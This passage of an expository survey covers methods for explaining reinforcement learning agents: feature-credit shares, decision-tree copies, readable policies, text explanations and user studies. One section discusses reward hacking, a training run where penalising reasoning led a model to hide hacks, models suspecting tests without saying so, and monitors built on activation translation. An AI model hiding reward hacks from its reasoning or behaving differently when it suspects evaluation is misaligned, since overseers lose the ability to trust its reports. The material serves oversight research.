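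Now suppose the floor is wet on half of all days. On wet days the short corridor has its usual risk and is worth 7, but on dry days it is safe and worth 10. The long corridor is always worth 8.1, so the robot takes it only on wet days. The robot's position is still known, so the averages cover only its arrivals at the junction. The results on a wet day are as follows.

| Known features | Probability of long corridor | Predicted value | Performance |
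|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 9.05 | 7.55 |
| Sensor only | 1 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Lamp only | 1 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Both | 1 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| **Share of each feature** | **+0.25** | **−0.475** | **+0.275** |

When nothing is known, the forecast is the average of a wet day and a dry one, (8.1 + 10)/2 = 9.05. The performance figure is lower, (8.1 + 7)/2 = 7.55, because the floor is actually wet and the robot would choose each corridor half the time.

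Each share is an average over the two orders in which the sensor and the lamp can be added. If the sensor is added first, it raises the probability of the long corridor from 0.5 to 1. If it is added second, it changes nothing, because the probability is already 1 with the lamp alone. The sensor's share is the average of 0.5 and 0, which is 0.25, and the lamp's share is the same.

The signs differ because learning that the floor is wet lowers the forecast but also keeps the robot out of the short corridor, which raises the return. Someone who read the −0.475 as a measure of the sensor's usefulness might remove the sensor, believing it hurts performance.

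A feature can also affect the action without affecting performance. Beechey and colleagues describe an agent that turns left at a junction because of a road sign, though turning right would have been just as quick. The sign is credited for the turn but not for the journey time. In noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, an agent that plays perfectly always draws, so the forecast never changes and every square's share of it is zero. By contrast, the shares of performance are largest for the two squares the opponent already holds in a row that the agent must block.

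### What the shares don't show

The robot's table would be the same whether or not the network used the lamp. If the network read only the sensor, the lamp would still get half the credit, because it carries the same information. Another method fills in unknown features by drawing them independently of the known ones. The sensor's share of the action would then be 0.5 and the lamp's 0, which correctly describes this network. But the calculation has to feed the network a wet floor with the lamp off, a combination it has never received as input, and other networks' outputs for such a combination might be little better than guesses. Beechey and colleagues prefer the first method for this reason, and stress that users need to know which method produced the numbers.

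They also warn against reading the shares as causes or as the agent's internal reasoning. Their own work shows how easily people find reasons for numbers. The 2023 paper explained why a taxi's y coordinate mattered more to its performance than its x coordinate in one state. The 2025 paper reports that the two were accidentally swapped, and that the explanation had considered only some of the combinations of features.

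Averaging these shares over the states a policy visits doesn't summarise the whole policy either. For actions and predicted values, the average is always zero. For example, the sensor adds 0.25 to the probability of the long corridor on a wet day and subtracts 0.25 on a dry one, so these shares cancel out. Averages for performance needn't be zero, but Beechey and colleagues leave open whether they mean anything useful.

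Calculating the shares also takes a lot of computation, because each additional feature doubles the number of combinations. The robot's 20 extra sensors alone have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations, and each requires an average over many states. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train further neural networks to estimate the shares. In a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, the mean squared error of the estimates fell below 0.01. Training took about the same number of steps in versions with 24, 30 and 36 features, so the method scales well. But nobody can calculate the exact shares for these larger games to check the estimates, and users who already could not read the policy network must also trust the additional networks.

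### Copying the network into a decision tree

The second approach replaces the unreadable network. A decision tree, which chooses an action through a series of tests on the state, can serve as a surrogate for the network or as the policy itself.

The obvious way to build a decision tree that imitates the network is to record the network at work and fit the tree to the states and actions. If the tree agrees with the network on 99% of steps and the errors are independent, the chance that it agrees for a whole run of 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The first error can also lead to more, because it may take the tree into a state that the network would never have entered and the recordings don't cover.

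Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, deal with this in a method called VIPER. It builds on an earlier algorithm, DAgger, which collects examples from the states that the copy itself reaches:

1. Run the network and record the states it visits and the actions it takes.
2. Fit a decision tree to these examples.
3. Let the tree act. For every state it reaches, record the action the network would have taken there.
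4. Add these examples to the earlier ones, and draw a new sample in which states where a mistake could cost more appear more often.
5. Fit a new tree to the sample. Repeat steps 3 to 5 many times and keep the tree that performs best.

VIPER also uses the weighting in step 4 for the first tree. The weight of a state is

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

This is the gap in value between the best and worst actions, which HIGHLIGHTS also uses to choose clips. It has the same weakness here, because if the robot can drive into a wall anywhere, its only real decision gets the least weight.

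The weighting matters because a tree that usually agrees with the network can still be a terrible policy. Bastani and colleagues show this with a task that has a limit of 30 steps and a maximum reward of 30. One policy disagrees with the best policy in only one state, but it misses the goal and earns 0. Another earns nearly 30 by reaching a different goal, even though it disagrees with the best policy almost everywhere. Choosing by agreement would favour the first policy.

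| Task | Nodes in VIPER's tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah (a running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three scores are the highest possible. DAgger without the weighting needed 7,967 nodes to match the perfect score in Atari Pong, ten times as many as VIPER. For a score of 20, it needed 3,459 nodes and VIPER needed 127. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), which searches for the best tree directly instead of copying a network, reports that VIPER's trees are not the smallest that would work.

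The Pong tree received a few numbers that a program had extracted from the screen image, such as the position and speed of the ball. Few people could make sense of a tree that tested the brightness of individual pixels instead.

### Policies that are readable from the start

Copying a policy can introduce errors, so some researchers directly train a readable policy, such as a tree, a set of rules, a formula or a short program. The policy is then its own explanation, so the two cannot differ. A developer can also correct a faulty rule by hand, which isn't possible with a neural network's weights.

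*Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) gives an example from factory scheduling, where a program decides which rule of thumb to use for picking the next job. One line of it chooses the job with the most work remaining if

1.00 + 0.79 LD − 0.84 AM + 1.20 AO − 0.84 JD − 1.84 ST > 0

AO measures how many operations are available and ST measures how much their durations vary. The signs show that the program favours this rule when there are many operations of similar length. A manager can also work out when the program's choice will change. If AO is 0.5 and the other three quantities, LD, AM and JD, are 0, the choice changes when ST passes 1.6/1.84, about 0.87. No one can do this with a large network. But a reader must know what the five abbreviations stand for to understand the formula, and the paper leaves studies with people to future work.

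The evidence is mixed on whether simple policies perform worse, which is the usual objection to them. Saulières describes formulas for continuous control that outperformed seven deep reinforcement learning methods. Another project used genetic programming, which improves formulas by repeated mutation and selection, to produce policies that did about as well as the baselines or better. In 2025, Delfosse and colleagues tested agents on altered Atari games, and the tree-based agents lost less of their performance than the standard networks did.

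Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, show where trees perform poorly. They copied trained networks into trees with at most 1,024 leaves, the end points that give an action. Higher scores are better in every task.

| Task | Tree | Network |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 488 | 500 |
| MountainCar | −102 | −101 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| Lunar Lander | 233 | 149 |
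| HalfCheetah | 5,023 | 8,898 |
| Walker2d | 1,815 | 3,917 |

The trees nearly matched the networks on the simpler tasks but lost 44% of the score in HalfCheetah and 54% in Walker2d, where the agent has to coordinate several joints. Part of this loss comes from the limit on tree size. Bastani and colleagues lost only 4% on a half-cheetah, though their tree was almost five times as large and copied a much weaker network. Since Ringer and Tokic's trees were copies, their results don't show how well a tree trained from scratch would have done. The performance lost in exchange for readability seems to depend mostly on the task, since a robot choosing between corridors may lose none and a running robot can lose half.

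### When a tree is too large to follow

A large decision tree can give usable local explanations even when it is too big to explain the whole policy. In an evenly balanced tree with 1,024 leaves, tracing one decision takes only ten questions, but understanding the whole policy means reading all 1,023. The half-cheetah tree has 4,878 questions, and reading them once at ten seconds each would take more than 13 hours.

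*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes a similar distinction. People can always look up the rules that led a VIPER tree to an action, but the paper doesn't count deep trees as interpretable because people can't work through a deep tree's calculations themselves.

Ringer and Tokic make trees smaller by pruning. Their most successful method removes the branches that the agent uses least, runs the policy again and keeps the change only if the average reward stays high enough. They reduced the CartPole tree to six leaves without losing performance. In a continuous version of Lunar Lander, the average score was 237 with 1,024 leaves, 164 with 126 leaves and 206 with 32. The 32-leaf tree fits on one page and kept most of the performance, but scores vary so much between runs that its improvement over the 126-leaf tree may be chance.

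Rarely used branches may handle emergencies. Suppose one branch of the delivery robot's tree makes the robot turn back at a closed door, which happens once in 1,000 trips and saves 28 points each time. Removing that branch lowers the average return by 0.028, less than 0.4% of 8.1. The smaller tree would pass a test that allows a 1% loss, and the test runs might not even include a closed door.

Researchers have not agreed on how large a tree can be before it becomes unreadable. Ringer and Tokic count leaves but admit that this may be a poor measure, since a larger tree that tests familiar features can be easier to follow than a small one that tests unfamiliar ones. For example, ten tests about doors and wet floors are easier to follow than three about the angular velocity of a joint.

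### Does the copy explain the original?

If the tree replaces the network as the policy, the question doesn't arise, because the tree then determines the behaviour. Bastani and colleagues use their trees this way. They also check them with software that can prove facts about them, which is far harder to do for a network. When they tried to prove that their tree for simplified Pong never loses, the software found a case where it does. If the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. They added one question to the tree and then proved that the corrected tree never loses.

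The original network did not make this mistake, so anyone who had used the tree to explain the network would have warned people about a fault the network didn't have. The network may also have faults that the tree doesn't, so a proof that the corrected tree never loses doesn't guarantee that the network never loses.

A tree that matches the network's score may still behave differently, because two policies can earn the same return in different ways. The Lunar Lander tree scored much higher than its network, so it can't have behaved in quite the same way. VIPER's weighting makes such differences likely, since it gives up accuracy in states where mistakes have little effect on the return to gain accuracy where they have a large one. This is sensible if the tree will replace the network, but it is a drawback if the tree is meant to explain it, because someone may ask why the network did something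 odd in a state where little was at stake.

A better test is how often the tree and the network choose the same action in the states that people will ask about. But even perfect agreement in those states isn't enough. Suppose the robot's network reads only the warning lamp, and the tree that copies it tests only the floor sensor. They agree on every trip, and the tree's explanation is that the robot avoids the short corridor when the floor is wet. If the bulb then fails while the floor is wet, the network sends the robot down the short corridor, but the tree still predicts the long one. The owner could have found this out beforehand by switching off the lamp when the floor was wet and comparing the network's choice with the tree's.

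## Explanations written by language models

People can run a decision tree and compare its choices with those of the network it copies, but they can't do this with an explanation written in English. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed et al., 2026) cites evidence that people prefer textual explanations to graphical ones regardless of their expertise, but also that textual explanations can make people rely too much on AI.

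Language models, which are neural networks that produce text, can write such paragraphs on demand. Sometimes the model describes another agent, such as the delivery robot. In other cases, the model is the agent and writes out its reasoning before it acts.

### Describing another agent

A language model could write "The robot avoids the short corridor because the floor is wet" about a robot that has no way of sensing a wet floor, and the sentence would read just as well. Terra and colleagues therefore give the language model only a small job. Their system answers questions such as "When will you take this action?" in four steps:

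1. **Query.** The language model turns the question into a database query, which fetches the matching records of the agent's states and actions.
2. **Simplify.** A program converts each number in a state into a level, such as low or high. It puts the boundaries where they best separate the agent's actions.
3. **Summarise.** The program groups similar states, drops the rarest ones in each group, and keeps the conditions that all the others share.
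4. **Write.** A fixed template turns these conditions into a sentence.

The researchers also gave the records to three language models and had them write the text. The models left out some of the information and made mistakes in presenting the rest.

To check an explanation, the system converts the explanation's conditions into rules that choose actions. Suppose the delivery robot has a sensor that measures how wet the floor is, and the system divides the readings into low and high. The robot reached the junction 50 times with a high reading. It took the long corridor 40 times and the short one the other 10 times, when the floor was only just wet enough to count as high. The system could then give "wetness is high" as a condition for both corridors, so a user who asked only about the short one would get a misleading answer.

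The system resolves such conflicts by following the rule with the highest weight. In the version that worked best, a rule's weight is the share of cases meeting its condition in which the agent took the rule's action. Here, the weights are 0.8 for the long corridor and 0.2 for the short one, so the system chooses the long corridor and is wrong on 10 of the 50 trips. The sentence alone does not show this error rate. If a state fits no rule, the system uses the rule with the closest conditions and records a gap in coverage.

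Terra and colleagues tested their system on three standard control tasks and on a simulated telephone network, where agents tilt antennas to improve the signal. With two levels per feature, the rules matched the agent's action 74.7% of the time on average. With five levels, this rose to 80.2%, but the explanations grew from about 15 sets of conditions to 20. The older question-answering method of Hayes and Shah produced no explanation for two of the tasks, because it used only two levels and found nothing that separated the actions.

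The system can also move the boundaries between levels to improve an explanation. On MountainCar, one way of doing this cut the average number of conditions listed under more than one action from 1.9 to 0.9. Another raised agreement with the agent from 91.6% to 93.7% but increased that average to 3.5, so a reader might find the more accurate explanation harder to use.

The rules can also be tested by running them in place of the agent. In MountainCar, the refined rules often completed the task. In CartPole, rules that matched 73% of the agent's actions kept the pole up for only about 17% of the longest time recorded, because a few wrong moves are enough to drop it. The table shows the results of both tests for the antennas.

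| Controller | Agreement with the agent | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | – | 0.554 |
| Rules with two levels | 70.4% | 0.544 |
| Rules with six levels | 80.2% | 0.505 |
| Rules from Hayes and Shah's method | 72.0% | 0.527 |

Of the three sets of rules, the one that agreed least with the agent earned the most reward. As with decision trees, the rules that perform best in an agent's place don't always explain it best.

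Even the agreement figures may be too favourable. Terra and colleagues scored the rules on the same 10,000 or so steps they had used to generate the explanations, so the figures don't measure how well the explanations would predict the agent's actions in new states.

A language model can safely write more of the explanation if the policy is already readable. In *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations* (2024), a language model explained formulas that an agent used to play Pong. It correctly identified the variables with large coefficients, and its explanation suggested that the agent relied more on the opponent's paddle than on the ball. Delfosse and colleagues found a similar reliance in another Pong agent by hiding the opponent. Some of the text was less convincing, such as a claim that the agent was less likely to move up when its paddle was already moving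 up, but a reader could check that claim against the formula.

### When the language model is the agent

Developers train many language models first on large amounts of text and then by reinforcement learning. The *state* is the text so far, including the task, any results from tools, and everything the model has written. The *action* is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The *reward* often comes only at the end, for example 1 if a program the model wrote passes its tests and 0 if it fails.

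Many of these models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This looks like the explanation that other model-free agents lack, because the agent gives reasons in ordinary language before it acts. These words also become part of the state, so they can affect what the agent does next.

But the network also does a great deal of computation to choose each token, and none of it has to appear in the text. As with the delivery robot, the reward doesn't depend on the reasons. If a model is rewarded for passing tests, it gets the same reward for a correct program whether the reasons it writes are true or false.

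Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some models can also control what they write in their reasoning, which would make it easier to leave something out of it. According to *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at this than any current model, but nobody knew this when it was released because the test for it didn't exist yet.

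### Penalising what the model writes

Suppose a language model controls the delivery robot and writes a sentence before each trip. The robot now gets its reward of 10 for scanning the parcel's label, which it is supposed to do at the customer's door. But it can also get the reward by scanning the label at the junction and never delivering the parcel. Earning reward through an unintended shortcut like this is called *reward hacking*.

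The designer notices the sentence "I'll scan the parcel here" in the robot's reasoning and subtracts 5 from the reward whenever it appears. If we treat the sentence and the robot's next move as one action, the returns are as follows.

| What the robot writes | What it does | Return before the penalty | Return after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'll take the long corridor" | Delivers the parcel | 8.1 | 8.1 |
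| "I'll scan the parcel here" | Scans it at the junction | 10 | 5 |
| "I'll take the long corridor" | Scans it at the junction | 10 | 10 |

Before the penalty, the robot gained nothing by hiding the shortcut. With the penalty, the best policy is to take the shortcut and write something false. If the designer could detect early scanning directly and subtract 5 for it, both ways of cheating would return 5 and the robot would deliver the parcel.

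Google made a mistake of this kind by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
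| Hacking-related words in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of reward hacks the model didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought that hacking had become rarer. If hacks rose by the same 26% as the signs of hacking, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46.

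This was a small run and not part of any production model. However, Google also looked at a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, and the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the drop, so Google avoids penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

The same problem could arise with any system that learns to write explanations. If the reward depends on whether an explanation looks acceptable, training can make explanations look better but less faithful. Reasoning can be incomplete even without this training pressure. At the start of Google's run, the model already failed to mention about one hack in nine.

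### Translating network activity into text

Researchers can also try to translate a model's activations, the numbers its network computes internally, into text. *LatentQA* trains a second language model to answer open-ended questions about activations, using activations paired with questions and answers. Researchers must already know what the activations in these training examples represent.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this requirement by using two copies of the model they want to explain. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a text z. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to recover the activation. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with the reward

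r = −‖h − ĥ‖²

where ĥ is the reconstructed activation. The closer ĥ is to h, the higher the reward. The researchers report the quality of the reconstruction on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect. Their finished systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This reward depends on how much information the text carries, not on whether a person likes it, but it doesn't guarantee that the text means what it appears to mean. If the two copies used "wet floor" as a code for a closed door, the reconstruction could be perfect while the text misled every reader. To keep the text readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies on ordinary summaries, then add a penalty that discourages the verbaliser from drifting too far.

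They also tested whether the text describes something that affects the model's behaviour. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it". The verbaliser's text for the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, and the model finished the couplet with "rabbit". The researchers then edited the text to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house". So the text had captured part of the model's plan, though not precisely enough for editing it to control the rhyme reliably.

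The same text also mentioned a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the couplet. Readers can catch an invented detail about the input by checking the input, but a false claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to detect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right even when the details were wrong, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They therefore look for recurring themes and check them with other methods.

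These translations can reveal things that the written reasoning leaves out. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while programming, such as deleting important files. The translations suggested that Claude suspected a test 16% of the time, although it never wrote this. On a popular set of programming problems, the figure was 26%, compared with less than 1% in ordinary conversations. If a model behaves well partly because it suspects a test, an explanation that omits the suspicion could give people too much confidence in how it will behave elsewhere.

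Nobody can check these percentages against what the model "believed", but signs of suspicion became less common when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the tests to be more realistic, which supports the percentages.

Anthropic also tried the method on a model trained to have a hidden motive. The motive produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. An automated investigator found the motive in only 12% to 15% of attempts when it had the translations. Without them, it succeeded in less than 3% of attempts, even when it had other tools for examining the network.

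The method takes too much compute to apply to every token of a long text, because the verbaliser writes hundreds of tokens for each activation. It also can't work directly on the delivery robot or a Sokoban player, because it relies on copies of the agent that can read and write. For language models, Lindsey writes that Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

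## Whether explanations help people predict and correct agents

An accurate explanation can fail to help people understand an agent, so researchers have to test it by giving it to people and asking them to use it. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) call an explanation's ability to change what people do its *actionability*. They argue that studies should measure actionability through people's behaviour, not only their opinions.

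### What the studies measure

Most user studies use one or more of five measures.

| Measure | A question about the delivery robot | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next action | Which corridor will it take? | The answer may be easy to guess |
| Naming the goal | Did training reward it for speed or for avoiding falls? | Researchers must train several agents with different rewards |
| Choosing the better agent | Which of these two robots would you use? | People can choose correctly without knowing why |
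| Spotting a fault | What is wrong with its estimate for the short corridor? | Researchers must already know of a fault |
| Rating | How well do you understand the robot? | This is an opinion, which may be wrong |

Someone who always answers "the long corridor" will predict the robot's choice at the junction every time without understanding why the robot makes it. Gyevnar and Towers therefore recommend that every study include a group that receives no explanation. They also point out that asking people to predict the next action isn't a fair test of an explanation that mentions that action, and that predicting one action may mean little when an agent takes thousands.

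They also suggest testing people by asking what would have to change for the agent to act differently. An owner who has read that the short corridor has a bad floor might answer that the floor would have to be repaired, which is wrong if the robot has stopped learning. The same owner might also rate the explanation highly.

### Naming an agent's goal

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* tested how well people could identify an agent's goal from four kinds of explanation. One Ms. Pac-Man agent was rewarded for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and the ghosts they make edible, a third for staying alive, and a fourth for losing a life quickly. Researchers showed 100 people moments from the games with an explanation of the agent's decision, and asked which goal the agent had. Each person answered four questions for each kind of explanation.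 Guessing would have given 25% correct answers.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Rated ease (1–5) | Rated understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

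The two explanations that covered the agent's future helped people identify its goal most often, but the result for expected rewards depended heavily on one goal. People identified the agent trained to lose a life in 50.5% of cases, because it was the only one that expected negative rewards. For the other three goals, they were right only about 30% of the time. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. The researchers suggest that the parts of the screen people considered important for each goal differed from those the networks relied on.

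The video's success also doesn't establish that explaining a decision works better than watching the agent play, because a clip of an agent chasing ghosts shows its behaviour directly. The study had no group without explanations. The sentence about the next action is close to that condition, since Gyevnar and Towers suggest such a sentence as a possible baseline.

The study counted an answer as correct if it matched the reward used in training. But a trained agent may pursue something else, as the agent that ignored the coin did. Some answers marked wrong may therefore have reasonably described what the agent did, especially since the researchers say their agents sometimes played poorly.

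### Why high ratings can mislead

People rated their understanding almost equally for the video and the sentence, though they were right nearly twice as often with the video. They gave expected rewards the lowest ratings, but their accuracy with them was the second highest. Confidence was sometimes misleading too. Answers people felt "very confident" about were right 60.3% of the time with the video but only 20.8% of the time with the sentence, which is below chance.

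Ratings can rise without any gain in performance because people judge an explanation partly by how easy it is to read. A familiar format may also raise ratings. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, people answered more questions correctly with the new summaries but showed little preference for them over the baseline, and the researchers suspect this is because the baseline's flowchart layout felt familiar. People may also like explanations that match their beliefs. In pilot tests for *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025), participants often rated a test question as more informative when it confirmed what they already believed.

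Ratings are still worth collecting, because people may not use a tool they dislike. Gyevnar and Towers recommend comparing the ratings with performance. An explanation that makes people confident but wrong may leave them worse off than no explanation.

### Saliency maps and reward bars

*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) compared saliency maps with reward bars, which split each action's value by kind of reward. The researchers invited 124 people with no training in AI to a two-hour laboratory session with a simplified strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, participants predicted which of four objects the agent would attack. They then saw its choice with saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions mainly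 on four principles that the agent's designers wanted it to follow.

People who saw both reward bars and maps wrote significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). Those who saw reward bars, with or without maps, also did better than those who didn't (p = 0.012). Seeing maps, with or without reward bars, made no significant difference (p = 0.086). But people who saw reward bars reported significantly more mental effort than those who saw only maps (p = 0.007).

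The results for prediction were much less encouraging. Accuracy varied widely between decision points and didn't improve as people saw more explanations. At three of the 14 points, people with both explanations did worst and people with neither did best. At one of these, the agent attacked the enemy with the lowest health. One participant without explanations predicted this by considering the enemies' health, while another with both explanations tried to weigh several factors and chose the wrong target.

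An earlier report on the same experiment, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), gives further signs of overload. People with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. At four other decision points, at least 75% of people without explanations were right, so explanations had little room to help. At another, 77% of all participants were wrong, and 68% of those who were right had seen reward bars.

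The reward bars also helped eight participants find a fault in the agent, which no one without them noticed. The agent's values included a large expected penalty for damaging its own side, often even when it was attacking an enemy. It had learned with SARSA, a relative of Q-learning whose values take account of the random actions an agent takes during training, and some of those actions had hit friendly targets. The random actions stopped after training, but the values still reflected them.

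Other studies of saliency maps have had mixed results. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (Iyer, Li and colleagues, 2018) found that maps of important objects and plain screenshots were equally helpful for predicting a Pac-Man agent's moves. But the maps did change people's predictions. In one trial, 60% of those with maps expected Pac-Man to keep going down, while 75% of those with screenshots expected it to go left, where there was a cherry.

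Greydanus and colleagues had more success when they asked non-experts to spot a planted fault. Participants watched videos of two Breakout agents, one of which relied on "hint" pixels added to its image. After the plain videos, 67.7% thought this agent mainly used the ball. After the same videos with saliency maps, 67.7% correctly named the hint pixels, and 58.1% said the other agent had the more robust strategy. Everyone saw the plain videos first, so a second viewing may have helped a little, but it is unlikely to explain why so many people noticed the pixels. Saliency maps seem most useful when a network relies on something obviously irrelevant to the task.

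### Adding explanations to summaries

Combining a summary of what an agent does in several situations with explanations of its decisions might tell people more than either could alone. Huber, Weitz and colleagues tested this in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* with 133 online participants and three Pac-Man agents. Participants saw five clips of each agent, chosen either at random or by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, with or without saliency maps. They described each agent's strategy, picked the objects they thought mattered most to it, and judged which agent in each pair was better.

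The choice of clips mattered more than the maps. People who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips were significantly better at picking the important objects than people who saw random clips, and were more satisfied. Without maps, they were also significantly better at choosing between agents. The maps made no significant difference to any task, although people who saw them with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips tended to write the best descriptions.

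Most participants didn't mention the maps when they explained their answers. One participant didn't know whether to prefer an agent that looked around the board or one that focused on a small area. The maps may be part of the problem. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in the full journal article that the maps don't distinguish between actions, so a map can't show why the agent went left instead of right.

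In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), Septon, Huber and colleagues replaced the maps with reward bars. Their final samples were 127 people for a driving game and 159 for Pac-Man. For each pair of rewards, such as those for speeding up and keeping to the right-hand lane, participants judged which the agent valued more. They saw situations chosen either at random or by HIGHLIGHTS, with or without the bars.

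Reward bars led to significantly more correct answers in both games (p < 0.02 for driving and p < 0.001 for Pac-Man). HIGHLIGHTS alone helped only in Pac-Man (p = 0.002), and adding it to reward bars did not significantly improve results overall. The combination may help when an agent's preferences are close in strength. One driving agent received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, and people judged it as follows.

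| Situations shown | Without reward bars | With reward bars |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 18% correct | 44% |
| HIGHLIGHTS | 26% | 55% |

The uncertainty ranges for 44% and 55% overlap, so the extra benefit of HIGHLIGHTS here could be chance.

The task also favoured reward bars. Asking which reward an agent values more is close to asking which bar is taller, and Septon and colleagues accept that the bars may have suited the task too well. For Pac-Man, they also used the agents' Q-values to help decide the correct answers. The study is good evidence that people without expertise can read reward bars, but it didn't test whether they can use the bars to predict actions.

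The agents' hybrid reward architecture is a further reason for caution about prediction. Its components can explain a choice without predicting what the agent will do next, as with the agent that got stuck below the treasure.

Ratings again did not match how well the explanations worked. In the driving game, satisfaction was about the same in all four groups. In Pac-Man, the three groups that saw reward bars, HIGHLIGHTS clips or both gave average ratings between 5.34 and 5.39 out of 7, although people with reward bars performed significantly better than those with only HIGHLIGHTS clips.

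There is less evidence about decision trees and text. *Understanding Your Agent* (2023) compared three kinds of explanation: text that a language model wrote from an agent's decision path, an automatic wording of that path, and explanations by a human expert. Participants could see what the agent did next, which helped them judge accuracy, but they only chose which explanation was more helpful. The comparison therefore can't show whether people predict the agent better by reading text or by following a tree.

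### Teaching with wrong examples

A teacher can choose demonstrations that help people work out an agent's rewards, instead of explaining its decisions one at a time. Suppose the delivery robot's owner knows everything except the penalty c for a fall. The short corridor is worth 9 − 0.1c, and the long one is worth 8.1. When the owner sees the robot take the long corridor, they can infer that c is greater than 9. Demonstrations in other buildings could narrow the range.

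An owner who thought the penalty for a fall was only 5 would expect the robot to take the short corridor, because that route would then be worth 8.5. An *erroneous example* targets this kind of mistake. The teacher shows the robot taking the short corridor, says that this is wrong, and asks the owner to explain the error and give the right route. Studies of mathematics teaching have found that such exercises can help students remember what they learn.

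Narayan tested the idea in a student report dated May 2025 and posted in August 2026. The examples came from wrong answers in an earlier study with the same lessons. If most wrong answers to a question gave the same route, Narayan used that route. Otherwise, Narayan looked for a mistaken belief that could account for most of them. For instance, two different wrong routes went through mud because people thought that crossing it carried a smaller penalty than taking two extra steps.

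The study began with 39 online participants, who learned about two simulated robots on small grids. One was a taxi that delivered packages, and the other could pick up a skateboard to make its later moves cheaper. Coloured shapes stood for things like mud, so people couldn't rely on what they already knew. Everyone saw the same correct demonstrations and answered practice questions about the same new layouts, with feedback on mistakes. The questions took three forms:

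- **Control (14 people):** predict the robot's route.
- **Self-explanation (13 people):** predict the route and explain the prediction.
- **Erroneous example (12 people):** explain what is wrong with a route, then give the right one and explain it.

Everyone then predicted routes in a final test, and 30 people returned for another test 24 to 36 hours later. Narayan counted correct routes and measured how much less reward each person's route earned than the best one. The table gives the p-values for differences between the three groups.

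| Measure | Immediate test | Delayed test | Change between tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct routes | 0.528 | 0.873 | 0.590 |
| Lost reward | 0.695 | 0.927 | 0.234 |

None of these differences was significant. The groups also didn't differ significantly in how much they felt the exercises had improved their understanding (p = 0.252) or in how taxing they found the learning (p = 0.352).

The abstract nevertheless says the findings suggest that erroneous examples and self-explanation improve retention. This is based on those two groups giving slightly more correct routes in the delayed test than in the immediate one, while the control group gave fewer. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Also, five of the 13 people in the self-explanation group didn't return for the delayed test, and those who did may have been more motivated. The study was too small to rule out a useful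 effect, and Narayan estimates that a better test would need 20 to 40 people per group.

The written explanations were more informative. Of the 25 people who wrote them, 15 reasoned mostly about costs and rewards, such as whether a detour was worth the extra steps. These 15 generally did better than people who copied earlier demonstrations or restated the task. But the other groups had at most four members each, and people who were already good at the task may have been more likely to reason this way.

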